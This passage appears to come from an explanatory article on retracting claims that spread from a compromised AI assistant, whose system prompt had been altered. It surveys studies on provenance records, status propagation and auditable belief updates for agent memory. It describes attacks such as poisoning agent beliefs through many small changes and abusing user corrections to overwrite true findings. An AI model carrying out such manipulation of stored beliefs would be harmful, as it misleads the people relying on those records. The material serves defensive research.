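| Memo: the supplier passed | The first answer, or the second audit | Falls | Stands |
| Memo: the supplier is the cheapest | The three suppliers' quotations | Stands | Stands |
| Approval of the purchase | Both claims in the memo | Falls | Stands |
| Assistant's later answer to the factory manager | The memo's claim about the audit | Falls | Stands |

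Suspending everything first prevents claims from surviving only because they support each other. Suppose the analyst had added the assistant's later answer to her memo as confirmation. The memo and the answer would then support each other, and a program that checked them one at a time might keep both. Doyle's method suspends both and restores neither until something outside the two supports it.

The reason in the first row is an assumption, so the company can withdraw many answers together if the attacker corrupted more than one. If staff find in the logs that the system prompt was altered on 3 March and restored on 17 March, the company can withdraw the assumption for those two weeks, and every answer from that period loses its support. Many of those answers will be true, and staff can restore them by checking them against the original documents.

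Truth maintenance corrects records, but it cannot undo what people have already done. If the factory has fitted the brakes, withdrawing the approval only helps the company work out which vehicles to recall.

### Records that must already exist

The method depends on somebody having recorded the reasons beforehand. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested how much these records help. A language model turned 300 abstracts about cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers, into a knowledge graph, which is a store of linked facts. The graph also contained summaries and facts that software had deduced from other facts. After withdrawing the retracted papers, Choudhary ran 300 searches and counted those whose top ten results included an item that no longer had support.

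| Clean-up | Searches returning an unsupported item |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Delete only facts taken directly from the retracted papers | 28.0% |
| Also delete whatever the recorded reasons no longer support | 0.8% |
| Also delete every summary that drew on a retracted paper | 0.4% |

Deleting only the direct facts, which Choudhary describes as the usual practice, did little because most of the problems were in what the system had derived from them. The equivalent at the manufacturer would be deleting the assistant's reply but leaving the memo in place.

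The model has to record its reasons when it creates each item, because rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would not have shown which items had depended on them. The model's output varied so much that two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

Those recorded reasons can also be wrong. Choudhary tested them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Across ten further sets of withdrawn papers, the reasons given for summaries failed this test in 41 per cent of 109 cases, and every failure kept a summary that should have been withdrawn. The system had stored one list of reasons for each whole summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep the other sentences in place after their own evidence was gone. When the model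 gave separate reasons for each sentence, they agreed with the test 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The analyst should likewise put her source beside the sentence about the audit, because a list at the end of the memo would not show which claims depended on the assistant.

Once the links between statements exist, following them is easy. When the program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) had the correct links, it found every statement affected by a withdrawal, directly or indirectly, in less than a microsecond per search. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing each claim's source, version and reason, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. The manufacturer would need the assistant's past answers, the passages it retrieved for them, every version of its system prompt, and a link from each order to the claims that justified it.

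### Claims that people remember or retype

The analyst retyped the answer without naming its source, so no program can trace her memo back to the assistant. The company could still search its files for the supplier's name and have somebody read every mention of an audit. This should find reworded copies that ordinary text comparison would miss, as long as they name the supplier. The company could also use the assistant's log to find who had asked about the supplier, then ask those people where they had used the answer.

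Nobody can delete the claim from a manager's memory or from a customer's copy of the memo. The company can still send the correct result to everyone who might have received the claim, and check the claim again whenever somebody tries to act on it. For example, if the ordering software requires a passed audit in the inspector's register, a manager who remembers the supplier as safe still can't order its brakes without one.

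Deleting the memo could remove evidence that investigators may need to explain why the company placed the order. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose keeping outdated records in an agent's memory and changing their status. When new evidence replaces a record, the system marks that record "superseded". Claims that depended on it become "needs verification", and decisions based on those claims become "historical only". The agent can then still use the old record to answer questions about the past, though it should not use it for current decisions.

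Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 questions about invented cases. The system gave three wrong answers, compared with 11 when it did not pass changes of status along the links. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had supplied the links themselves. The system can still use a claim marked "needs verification" to answer current questions, though it gives the claim lower priority. That may be fine for a restaurant recommendation, but the purchasing agent should hold an order for brakes until somebody has verified the audit.

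### Auditable changes to what agents believe

Another approach is to check each change before it enters an agent's memory. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Liverpool use "belief" for any stored claim that guides an agent's actions, without supposing that the agent believes things as people do. Their system handles a change in three stages:

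1. The model proposes the change and lists its evidence.
2. Software checks where the evidence came from, and counts sources that trace back to the same origin as dependent on each other.
3. The system accepts the change, limits how far it can shift the belief, rejects it, or quarantines it. A quarantined change can't affect actions or reach other agents until somebody has verified it.

The system logs the evidence, the checks and the decision so an investigator can later see why a belief changed. It also compares the total change in a belief with the total evidence for it, because an attacker could otherwise shift the belief in many small steps.

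In a test with four rounds of messages, an unprotected agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes. Accepting changes only from sources with a verified identity cut this to 24. The full system accepted none, and it allowed all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved, some of which were corrections. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on shared origins and accumulated change, the number of unsafe changes accepted returned to 74. They have not yet tested the system against forged records of origin or a corrupted registry.

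An attacker could also misuse the correction process. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that accepts a user's correction to a weakly held belief even when its stored documents contradict the user, and warns that a hostile user could rewrite any such belief. At the manufacturer, somebody could get the inspector's genuine finding withdrawn by reporting it as an error. The company should therefore require evidence from the inspector before it withdraws an audit result, just as it should before it accepts one. If it has kept the old finding and the reasons for it, it can restore them when it discovers that the withdrawal was wrong.
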